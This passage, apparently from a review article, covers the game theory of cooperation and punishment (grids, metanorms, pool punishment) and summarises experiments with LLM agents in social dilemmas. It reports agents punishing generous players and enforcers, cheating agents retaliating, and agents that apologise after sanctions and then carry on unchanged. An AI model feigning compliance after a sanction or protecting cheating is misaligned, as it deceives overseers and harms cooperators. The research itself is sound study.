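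Rand and colleagues suggest that the teenagers may have experimented more than their own older participants. Among those older participants, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 5.1% of the time when *b*/*c* exceeded *k*, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. Random switching breaks up clusters of cooperators. In theory, a rate of 5.1% raises the *b*/*c* ratio that cooperation needs with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99, so a somewhat more erratic population might need more than 5.67.

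The two switching rates also suggest that both experiments could reflect the same kind of behaviour. Perhaps people respond to their neighbours' cooperation whatever the payoffs, but the payoffs affect how often a cooperator switches to defection. With large benefits and few neighbours this is rare, so conditional cooperators keep seeing cooperation around them and have little reason to stop. When it happens more often, neighbours respond by defecting too, which leads still more people to defect.

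Rand and colleagues also propose a more specific version, in which people cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. With four neighbours, a cost of 1 per neighbour and a benefit of 6, cooperating costs 4 and a single cooperating neighbour returns 6. If the benefit were 3, it would take two such neighbours to avoid a loss. One cooperating neighbour is enough exactly when the benefit-to-cost ratio *b*/*c* exceeds the number of neighbours *k*, so the *b*/*c* > *k* rule could predict people's behaviour even if nobody copies anyone.

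This version does not fit the Aragón experiment. A cooperator there could never earn less than zero, which was also the payoff for mutual defection, so students who only wanted to avoid a loss could have kept cooperating. They may have resented exploitation even when it cost them nothing. Repeating the ring experiment with neighbours' earnings hidden would help show whether people copy success or just try to break even, because only copying success requires that information.

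### Language models in the same experiment

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Aragón experiment with LLM agents, using the same networks and payoffs. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own earnings. In every round, the agent read its own and its neighbours' last moves and earnings, then chose between "GREEN" and "BROWN". The researchers labelled the moves with colours so that the models would be less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

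They first ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the grid. Cooperation varied markedly between models. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the students, so they used it for most of the remaining tests. The table gives average cooperation and, in brackets, the standard deviation between individuals in percentage points.

| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
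| Network with hubs, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Network with hubs, neighbours reshuffled every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The researchers chose Llama 4 because it resembled people on the grid, so the similar average there is weak evidence that the model behaves like people. The finding that hubs again made hardly any difference is stronger evidence, because they did not choose the model for its behaviour on the other network.

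If keeping the same neighbours helps cooperation, reshuffling them should reduce it. The agents cooperated less with reshuffled neighbours on the grid, but more on the network with hubs. People cooperated about 8 points less with reshuffled neighbours on both networks, but they always played those rounds second and may have learned to defect by then. The agents read only about the previous round, so such gradual learning cannot explain their results.

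The agents were also much more alike than the students. If every agent on the grid had chosen with the same fixed probability in each of the 51 rounds, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The observed figure was 6.9, so there was little sign of lasting differences between agents. This is unsurprising, since they were copies of one model with the same instructions and the same number of neighbours. On the network with hubs, the variation was close to the human level, probably because an agent with 16 neighbours reads something quite different from an agent with two.

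Like people, the agents generally responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated, but they responded differently. On the grid, the probability that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points. After a defection, the gap was 22 points, and the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from the students. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones, but the decision rules still differed.

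Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues analysed how agents responded to their neighbours' moves, not to their earnings, so the agents may have done some copying of successful neighbours. If such copying had been the main influence, though, cooperation should have been far higher. The prompt also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which the researchers note substantially affected behaviour. Agents that know they are dealing with other software may act differently.

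### Shortcuts and hubs among agents with personalities

Network structure seemed to matter more in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025). Qiu put 50 agents on several networks and gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. All the agents ran on a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Qiu measured cooperation as the share of links on which both agents cooperated.

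Some of Qiu's networks were "small worlds", in which most links join nearby agents and a few are shortcuts to distant ones. When he raised the share of rewired links from 10% to 50%, cooperation fell from 45.6% to 36.7%. Two repetitions with other random starting conditions gave smaller declines, from 62.7% to 58.1% and from 51.0% to 47.8%. With 300 agents, cooperation fell only from 49.8% to 49.5%, and with two other small models by less than a percentage point. Cooperation fell every time, but it varied more with the starting conditions than with the share of rewired links.

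Qiu explains the decline by saying that tight local clusters protect cooperators and shortcuts expose them. This is hard to reconcile with his own figures, because cooperation was highest on the network where an agent's neighbours were least often linked to each other, a "regular" network in which every agent had four neighbours.

The effect of hubs was larger. Qiu changed the personalities of the five most connected agents in a network where a few agents had many links. Cooperation averaged 67.5% when these five had a type whose description mentions valuing harmony and cooperation, 28.0% when they had a commanding, goal-oriented type, and 43.8% with randomly assigned personalities. Part of this difference would appear even if nobody else reacted, because the five agents' own moves count toward the average. If each had ten neighbours, they would take part in about half of the network's 96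 links.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect cooperation.

| | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Qiu |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 625 or 604 | 50, with checks at 100 and 300 |
| Choice in each round | One move for all neighbours | A separate move for each neighbour |
| Information about neighbours | Last moves and earnings | Past moves, personality type, share who cooperated |
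| Instructions | Maximise own earnings | Follow the assigned personality |
| Comparison with people | Yes | No |

The Aragón replication is the better test of whether keeping the same neighbours helps cooperation, because it has a human benchmark and controls with reshuffled neighbours. It is weak evidence about agents with strong and differing dispositions, for whom Qiu's results make it plausible that the choice of hubs matters. Neither study supports the idea that LLM agents copy successful neighbours. Qiu's agents could not have done so, since they never learned what their neighbours had earned. When he removed the count of neighbours who had cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%, whereas removing the record of past moves changed little. The agents therefore seem to have followed what their neighbours did.

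### Newer models

Tests of more recent models have mostly dropped the network, but they show how the models respond to other agents. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied five models that companies might use to run many agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, they risk losing everything they have kept.

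Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money. Several could identify which choice had the higher expected payoff but still hardly changed what they did. Every model contributed something even when its scripted partners made any contribution a waste.

Agents like these mostly stick to a default rather than copying successful partners or calculating a best reply. If they behaved the same way on a network, its shape would affect who benefits from their cooperation but not how much they cooperate.

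*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares five language models with a simulated population whose members copy one another based on payoff. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves every best reply unchanged, but it makes the copying population more sensitive to differences in success. As the stakes grew, that population moved towards defection, while the language models, taken together, became more cooperative. The comparison shows a contrast but is not a strict test, because the models are fixed while the population changes under selection.

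### Where copying does occur

Users and companies may copy more successful peers even if their agents don't. Someone whose agent does badly can switch to the model or instructions that a more successful colleague uses. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who do this. According to Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), newer models made outcomes worse for society in that setting.

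Zúñiga Bolívar had four recent language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then let the higher-scoring strategies spread in a population of 12. When the three kinds started in equal numbers and every move was carried out as intended, the aggressive strategies took over in at most 27% of runs, below the one-third expected by chance. When one move in ten went wrong, they took over in up to 40%. With the same error rate but two-thirds of the population aggressive at the start, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

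Which model spreads can depend on whether users compare results within one group or across several. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their five models would spread if users copied the higher earners. In a population of six, which is a single group, the model that contributed least spread, because the lowest contributor always earns more than the rest of its group. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Low contributors earn more than their partners, but they also make the whole group more likely to miss the target.

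None of these populations has a network. Even with one, copying among users would produce spatial reciprocity only if users copied their neighbours. The derivation of *b*/*c* > *k* assumes that strategies spread to adjacent sites, which gives a cooperator one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. A company that chooses its agent from a public ranking may be copying a firm it never deals with, so cooperators may not end up next to one another. Suppliers that adopt the agents of their most profitable trading partners are closer to the grid model.

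Other deployments don't resemble it. In the energy experiment, all four agents were copies of one model, so a more successful agent had no different strategy for the others to adopt. Agents with different owners may keep the same instructions for months, whatever their neighbours earn, and respond only to what they read during a task. And when a developer replaces a model, all the agents that run on it can change at once, wherever they are in the network.

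## Punishment by peers

Agents in the grid models can only cooperate, defect or copy. Real agents can also respond to a free-rider directly. In peer punishment, an individual agent gives something up to penalize another for a violation. It might turn down a profitable deal with a partner that cheats, or spend computing time documenting a complaint. Theorists usually reduce this to two numbers, the punisher's loss and the violator's loss. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for example, each punisher contributes to the public good and then loses some payoff for every defector in its group, and the defector loses a larger amount.

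### The second-order free-rider problem

In the group of five from the public goods game, each agent starts with 10 tokens and contributions are multiplied by 3. In this example, two agents contribute and punish, two contribute but never punish, and one keeps its tokens. Each punisher pays 1 token to fine the free-rider 6 tokens.

| Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contributes but does not punish | 24 |
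| Contributes and punishes | 24 − 1 = 23 |
| Free-rider | 34 − 12 = 22 |

The fines work. Without them the free-rider would have earned the most, and now it earns the least. It would have had 30 tokens if it had contributed. But the agents who do best are the two who left the punishing to others. The argument that punishment will therefore die out runs as follows:

1. Where enough agents punish, free-riding pays less than contributing.
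2. Each act of punishment costs the agent that carries it out.
3. The whole group benefits when punishment deters free-riding, including members who never punish.
4. As long as there is anyone to punish, contributors who don't punish therefore earn more than those who do.
5. Agents tend to adopt whatever behaviour earns more.
6. Punishers therefore become rarer until free-riding pays again.

In the example this happens quickly. If one of the two punishers stops, the free-rider earns 28, again the highest payoff in the group.

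Peer punishment can last only if one of these steps fails. Axelrod tried to penalize agents that didn't punish. Spatial models separate punishers from the cooperators who would exploit them. Many people punish even when they lose money by it.

### Boldness and vengefulness

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, simulated 20 players who each get four opportunities to defect, for instance by cheating in an exam. Defecting raises a player's score by 3 points and lowers every other player's by 1. Each opportunity has a known chance, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given player will see the defection. Players who see a defection can punish it, which lowers their own score by 2 points and the defector's by 9.

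A strategy consists of two traits, boldness and vengefulness. A player defects whenever the chance of being seen is lower than its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. In Axelrod's example, a player called Lee has a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7. Lee defects once and gains 3 points, but someone punishes him and he loses 9. He loses 36 points because other players defect 36 times, and another 18 because he punishes nine of those defections. He finishes with −60.

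After the four opportunities, the strategies of high scorers spread, those of low scorers disappear, and a few mutate. Axelrod preferred to think of this as players imitating those who do better.

His five runs all began with boldness and vengefulness near one half. Suppose each of the 19 other players has a 10% chance of seeing a defection and punishes half of the defections it sees. A defector can then expect about one punishment, which takes away three times what it gained by defecting. Boldness therefore fell sharply at first. Vengefulness then fell too, because punishers lost 2 points each time and got no direct benefit. Once hardly anyone punished, boldness could rise again. After 100 generations, the runs were at different stages of this process. One had a partly established norm, two had little boldness and little vengefulness, and two had a great deal of boldness and almost no vengefulness.

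### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, a norm of punishing those who see a violation and let it pass. When its allies refused in 1982 to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline, for example, the United States imposed sanctions on foreign companies that kept supplying them. In the simulation, a player who noticed another ignoring a defection could make that player lose 9 points, and the punisher again lost 2. Vengefulness now protected a player from punishment. It rose quickly in all five runs and drove boldness down, although Axelrod noted that the norm would still collapse if vengefulness started too low.

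The result depends on each player being exactly as vengeful towards bystanders as towards defectors, an assumption Axelrod called critical. Without that link, a player could punish defectors but avoid the burden of punishing bystanders, and the free-rider problem would recur one level up. Axelrod guessed that people's anger works this way, but he described the role of metanorms as speculative.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed, even with the link.

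The norm collapses because it suppresses boldness so well. When boldness is very low, players defect only when hardly anyone can see them, and a player who sees such a defection and ignores it is just as unlikely to be noticed. Each of the 18 other players who might notice would take 9 points from the player who ignored it, while punishing the defection uses up 2 points. Even if all 18 always punish, ignoring the defection loses fewer points on average when each has less than about a 1.2% chance of noticing. Lenient players then gain ground, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance while nobody defects, because vengeful and lenient players then score the same.

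Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. In one round, a player could gain at most 3 points by defecting, but could lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing it by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed when they instead spread strategies by repeatedly picking two players at random and copying the one with the higher score. But raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in almost all runs. Players then defected when others were more likely to see them, which gave everyone more occasions to punish leniency.

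Metanorms can therefore establish a norm quickly, but in this model they maintain it only if visible violations keep occurring. When violations become rare, a group of agents may lose its willingness to punish without anyone noticing.

### People who punish at a loss

In a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people spent their own money to punish free-riders they would never meet again. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each player had 20 tokens and every member received 0.4 tokens for each token anyone contributed. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from one of them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used a similar game in 2008, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites both studies for an average final-round contribution of 3.0 tokens without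 punishment and 15.2 with it.

When punishment is possible, contributions are usually higher from the first round, as Perc and colleagues point out, so the threat works before anyone has been punished. But each time a member pays 1 token to remove 3 from another, the group loses 4 tokens, while each token contributed gains it only 0.6. If all four members raise their contributions from 3.0 to 15.2, the group gains about 29 tokens per round, enough to cover at most seven such penalties.

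People who punish for no material gain contradict the argument's assumption that agents adopt whatever earns more. Alternatively, punishing may bring a material gain outside the game. Perc and colleagues describe experiments in which bystanders punish selfish behaviour more often when others can observe them. Other players then trust the punishers with more money, and the punishers do return more. An agent with a lasting public identity might likewise recover what it loses by punishing, but an anonymous one could not.

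The 2008 study covered groups in 16 cities and found that punishment was beneficial in only some of them. In some places, people also punished those who had contributed generously. Perc and colleagues report that such "antisocial punishment" is more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law are weak. One likely source is free-riders taking revenge on the people who punished them. Antisocial punishment removes the deterrent to free-riding, whatever the motive. In the group of five, a fine of 6 outweighs the 4 tokens that an agent gains by free-riding. If contributors are just as likely to pay that fine, an agent again gains 4 tokens by free-riding.

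### How punishers can win on a grid

Punishers can also spread among agents that only copy successful others, provided the agents interact locally. This doesn't require reputation or the freedom to stay out of the game, which earlier explanations had relied on. Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund found in 2003 that the option to punish greatly increased cooperation in a spatial public goods game. Helbing and colleagues showed in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010) that punishers can displace the cooperators who don't punish.

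Nowak and May's grid game shows why. In this example, the temptation payoff is 1.8, and a punisher gives up 0.2 of its own payoff to reduce each defecting neighbour's by 0.5. The comparison is between a large area of plain cooperators and a large area of punishers, each with a straight edge facing defectors.

| | Plain cooperators | Punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the edge | 5 | 5 − 3 × 0.2 = 4.4 |
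| Defector facing it | 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 | 5.4 − 3 × 0.5 = 3.9 |
| What happens | The edge stays where it is | The edge advances |

Under these conditions, a three-by-three block of plain cooperators stays at nine agents, while a block of punishers grows to 21 after one round and 37 after two. The punishers spread by taking territory from defectors that plain cooperators could not take, so they never have to beat the plain cooperators directly. Where punishers and plain cooperators border only each other, both earn 8 and neither has a reason to change.

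This works only while the two kinds of cooperator face the defectors separately. If a single plain cooperator stands between punishers on the advancing edge, it still earns 5, while the punishers on either side earn 4.4. Each of the three defectors that touch it is now fined twice instead of three times and also earns 4.4. All three copy the plain cooperator because it is the most successful agent they can see. Plain cooperation therefore spreads, although only the punishers gave up earnings to fine the defectors.

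Separation doesn't help if the fines are too small. Along a straight edge, punishers advance only if the fine minus its cost is greater than the temptation minus 5/3. At a temptation of 1.8, the fine must exceed its cost by more than 0.13, so a fine of 0.3 at a cost of 0.2 would not move the edge. Punishers also stop gaining on plain cooperators when no defectors are left, because the two groups then earn the same. This is consistent with Helbing and colleagues' finding that having some defectors can greatly speed up the punishers' victory over plain cooperators.

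All of this assumes that agents copy their most successful neighbours, which neither the students nor the LLM agents in the Aragón experiment seemed to do. Researchers therefore have to test directly how LLM agents use punishment.

### Language models with the option to punish

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test, using three models that are now several generations old. Twelve copies of one model played a game in which agents were randomly paired and a donor could give away part of its resources, with the recipient getting twice that amount. No two agents met again, but donors learned what the recipient had given in the previous round and how the recipient's own partner had behaved before that. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued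 for ten generations.

Agents could already respond to a stingy partner by giving it less. With only this response available, cooperation took hold in three of five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three started with average donations of 50% or more, while the two that failed started at 44% and 47%. GPT-4o agents gave less over time, and cooperation collapsed in several populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash after a promising start.

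In a second version, donors could also spend resources to take away twice as much from the recipient.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Somewhat higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

Gemini agents clearly wasted resources on punishment, but it is less certain that Claude agents used it well. Claude agents must have punished only about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat alone may have helped, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. But populations of the same model had differed widely even without punishment, so with only five runs, the improvement could be due to chance.

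The ranking of developers has not lasted either. Zúñiga Bolívar found that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative of the four newer models he tested, though he used a different game with no punishment option.

Teo ran the human experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. The agents played in groups of four and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another member. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the last round.

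| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | Low contributors |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
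| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any size. Three of the models directed more of it at generous agents, as people do in some societies. Revenge was apparently not the motive, because agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, and two of the three models already singled out high contributors in the first round. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference to contributions.

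The pattern of who punished whom is unreliable because it changed with the wording, and because the program counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. The models are also small by current standards. Only the largest concentrated its punishment on low contributors, so more capable models might do better, but one model is weak evidence for that.

A simpler reason why the fines had no effect may be that Teo's neutral instructions explained the payoffs but didn't ask the agents to earn as much as they could. A fine deters an agent only if the agent acts as though it has something to lose, which Anagnou and Salge (2026) call a "stake" in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. In the studies they review, researchers mostly supplied the stake themselves. Vallinder and Hughes, for instance, told their agents to maximise their final resources. Such experiments show that LLM agents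 can sustain a norm when someone gives them a score to protect, but they reveal little about an agent that is told to "get a good deal" and also has a trained tendency to be helpful to the other side.

Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' ability to affect one another and checking whether the pattern of behaviour disappears. They also warn that an LLM agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve, and then carry on as before. Any test of punishment therefore has to measure how agents behave after a sanction.

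### Metanorms among language models

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) adapted Axelrod's game for seven GPT-4 agents. An agent could take a test worth about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more, and everyone then learned who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, a speaker could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another agent. The prompt gave each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness.

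Under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punish those who let cheats go. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that metanorms emerged, but the cases they describe look more like the opposite, with agents punishing the enforcers. In two of ten discussions among very bold and vengeful agents, nearly everyone had cheated, and the others punished those who had punished cheating, judging that they were disrupting order. In two more discussions, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent for punishing another cheat.

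This outcome is consistent with a 1992 finding by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, cited by Anagnou and Salge, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. A group of cheats can therefore use it to protect cheating. In the payoffs that Horiguchi and colleagues list, cheating also causes no loss to others, so honest agents had no material reason to object.

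Researchers described agents' personalities in words and let the successful ones spread. Cheats soon disappeared in two of five trials, but another trial ended with many of them.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues tested Boyd and Richerson's model with eight Llama 3 agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025). The agents ate in groups that split the bill equally, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. Some had instructions to order the cheap meal and punish anyone who didn't. "Moralists" also punished those who failed to punish. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them, and the cheap one from then on. After each meal, a formula determined whether an agent switched to the strategy of an agent with a higher payoff.

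When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 or 6, the punishing strategies displaced the reluctant cooperators. When the language model chose the amounts, reluctant cooperators took over, apparently because the penalties were too small to make their strategy unprofitable. However, each condition had only one run. The agents also followed their assigned strategies without error, and the formula determined which strategies were copied. The experiment therefore shows mainly that Llama 3 can act out a mathematical model, and provides little evidence about whether LLM agents would adopt metanorms themselves.

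LLM agents may not choose ordinary peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), they deliberated about rules for their own group in 30 runs across three environments, including a public goods game in which an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. They never proposed a rule for agents to punish one another at their own expense, although an evolutionary search for good rules did produce one. The agents often wrote penalties into their rules but left an overseer or the simulation to impose them.

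## Fees for shared enforcement

An overseer needs resources to impose penalties. In pool punishment, agents provide them by paying a fee into a common fund before they know whether anyone will free-ride. They owe the fee even if nobody does.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When | What happens to an agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Agents that choose to punish | After a violation | Nothing, unless others punish the failure to punish |
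| Pool punishment | Agents that choose to pay the fee | Before anyone free-rides | Nothing, unless the fund also fines those who don't pay |
| Tax | Every agent | On a schedule | The models assume that no agent can refuse |
| Tribute | A weaker agent | When a stronger one demands it | The stronger one attacks |

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied a fund of this kind in 1986. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues call his study the first experiment on public goods games with punishment. They also point out that the users in some of Ostrom's cases finance their own enforcement.

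### Payoffs with a fee and a fine

Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, add a fund to the public goods game. Each contributor in a group of *G* agents gives 1, and the multiplication factor is *r*. A fee-payer contributes like the others and also pays a fee *γ* into the fund. A defector gives nothing and pays a fine *β*, provided that at least one member of the group has paid the fee. If *N* members contribute, with or without paying the fee, the payoffs are

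contributor: *rN*/*G* − 1

fee-payer: *rN*/*G* − 1 − *γ*

defector: *rN*/*G* − *β*

Take five agents, a factor of 3 and a fee of 0.2. Four agents contribute, two of them pay the fee, and one defects. (This is the group from the earlier examples, with 10 tokens counted as 1 and the endowment left out.)

| Agent | Before the fine | With a fine of 0.5 | With a fine of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who withholds the fee | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
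| Fee-payer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Defector | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The fine needed to change a defector's behavior depends on how the defector chooses its strategy. An agent that calculates the payoff from switching will contribute once the fine exceeds 0.4, because it would earn 2 if all five contributed. An agent that imitates success compares current earnings instead. With a fine of 0.5, the defector still earns more than anyone else, so imitators copy it. Contributors out-earn the defector only if the fine is above 1, and fee-payers do so only if it is above 1.2. A fine that deters an LLM agent capable of this calculation may therefore be too small to stop users from switching to whichever agent earns most.

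A fine on defectors, however large, does not remove the temptation to withhold the fee. A fee-payer that stops paying earns 1.4 instead of 1.2, and the fund continues as long as the other fee-payer stays. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, except that the last fee-payer can have a reason to keep paying. Suppose a fine of 0.5 keeps all five agents contributing and only one of them pays the fee. That agent earns 1.8 and the others earn 2. If it stops, the fine disappears, and if everyone then free-rides, they all earn nothing. An agent that looks ahead would rather pay than let the fund close, but would prefer somebody else to pay, as in the snowdrift game. An agent that imitates higher earners compares only current payoffs, so it would stop paying.

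The obvious remedy is to fine agents that withhold the fee. A fund can do this more easily than peers can, because fee payments show who supports enforcement before any violation occurs, even if everybody contributes. Peer punishers reveal themselves only when there is a violation to punish, which is one reason the metanorm in Axelrod's simulation eventually collapsed.

### The fund in a well-mixed population

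Sigmund and colleagues examined whether such a fund could become established among agents that only imitate success. In their version, an agent's contribution is shared only among the other members of its group, the fine grows with the number of fee-payers, and agents can stay out of the game for a fixed payoff. Their main example has groups of up to five, a factor of 3, a fee of 0.7, a fine of 0.7 for each fee-payer in the group, and a payoff of 1 for staying out.

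If everyone contributes and pays the fee, each agent earns 1.3. An agent that contributes but withholds the fee earns 2, so others copy it and the fund runs out of supporters. If the fund also fines non-payers, an agent that withholds the fee in a group with four fee-payers is fined 2.8 and ends up with −0.8.

The table gives the long-run shares for a population of 100. They are calculated from formulas that Sigmund and colleagues derived for agents that always copy a higher earner and rarely try something at random.

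| Punishment available | Only defectors face fines | Non-payers or non-punishers face fines too |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | 14% fee-payers | 100% fee-payers |
| Peer punishment only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers, 0.3% fee-payers | 100% fee-payers |

Fining those who fail to punish makes no difference to peer punishers, because the occasion rarely arises, but the fund's survival depends on it. When both systems are available, the fund also fines peer punishers, since they haven't paid its fee. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to real institutions, which usually forbid people to take the law into their own hands.

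The fee-payers win but earn only 1.3 per agent, while a population of peer punishers with nobody left to punish earns 2. Sigmund and colleagues write that "efficiency is traded for stability." When about one update in a hundred was a random switch of strategy, cooperation based on peer punishment broke down and most agents stayed out of the game. Cooperation based on the fund withstood much more random switching.

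Neither system emerges if participation is compulsory, because a lone fee-payer among free-riders gives up 1.7 and gets nothing back. If agents can stay out, abstention replaces free-riding, because abstainers earn 1 and free-riders who meet only each other earn nothing. Two fee-payers who then meet earn 1.3 each, and others copy them. Agents that depend on a shared electricity reserve can't leave, so neither system would emerge among them on its own. A designer can instead start with a population in which everyone pays. By the arithmetic above, a lone deviator then does badly whether or not agents can opt out.

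Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, raise a puzzle about how such fees begin. Fining people for withholding a fee presupposes that the group already regards withholding it as wrong, but nobody has a reason to think so before the fund exists. Sasaki and colleagues conjecture, without a formal model or data, that the rule may begin with the arbitrary punishment of an outsider, which leads onlookers to infer wrongly that the victim broke a rule. This puzzle is also easier for a designer, who can write the rule into the software before the first agent joins.

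### How a grid keeps the fund alive

On a grid, the fund can survive even if nobody fines the agents that withhold the fee. In Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc's model, each agent plays in five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. It then compares its total payoff with a random neighbour's and is likely to copy that neighbour if the neighbour earned more.

With a factor of 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79 per group, agents facing each other across a long straight edge earn the following.

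| Who meets | Payoffs | Who advances |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors without the fee and defectors | 2.2 and 2.8 | Defectors |
| Fee-payers and defectors | 1.7 and −0.36 | Fee-payers |
| Contributors without the fee and fee-payers | 5 and 4.5 | Contributors without the fee |

Defectors, plain contributors and fee-payers replace one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so all three persist in shifting patches. Peer punishment does not produce this cycle, because peer punishers earn as much as plain contributors once the defectors have gone, while fee-payers must still pay the fee.

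Within the cycle, a higher fine lowers the share of agents that support the fund. The fine weakens defectors, who limit the spread of contributors that don't pay the fee, so these non-payers gain at the expense of fee-payers. A higher fee can raise the share of fee-payers through a similar indirect effect. With a very low fee and a moderate fine, fee-payers can take over the whole grid, but raising the fine further brings the non-payers back.

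If the fine is too small relative to the fee, only defectors survive. Along a straight edge between fee-payers and defectors, each fee-payer pays in five groups, but the defector opposite can be fined in only four, because its fifth group contains no fee-payer. The fine must therefore rise by 0.125 for each 0.1 added to the fee, which matches the boundary that Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc found in simulations with little randomness.

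The simulation also needed more than two million agents to reach the cycle reliably from a random start. In a randomly mixed population of about 152,000, non-payers died out early and everyone ended up paying the fee. With the same payoffs but a prepared starting arrangement, all three strategies survived, and this mixture could invade territory held by fee-payers. For groups of a realistic size, chance in the early rounds may matter more than which outcome is most stable in theory.

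However, according to the summary in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, Perc later found that pool punishment in structured populations lasts only if sanctions also prevent second-order free-riders from prevailing. The fund may survive on a grid without such sanctions in some conditions, but having a grid is a poor reason to leave them out.

### Peers against the fund

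Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, put both kinds of punisher on the same grid, again without fines for non-payers. Fee-payers died out when a peer punisher's fine was as large as the fund's, even though a peer punisher had to pay separately for every defector it fined.

Fee-payers did better when each act of peer punishment had a quarter of the cost and a quarter of the effect. If the fee was also very low, they could displace both plain contributors and peer punishers. But for some fees and fines, the two systems undermined each other and only defectors remained. A large enough block of fee-payers could drive back the defectors until a single plain contributor or peer punisher appeared inside the block. Because this agent avoided the fee, its neighbours copied it, and defectors then overran these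 less well-protected agents. Adding weak peer punishment to a working fund can therefore be worse than having the fund alone.

### Taxing everyone

A tax prevents second-order free-riding because members cannot opt out of paying it. In the group of five, two fees of 0.2 raise 0.4. A tax of 0.08 on each member, including the defector, raises the same amount.

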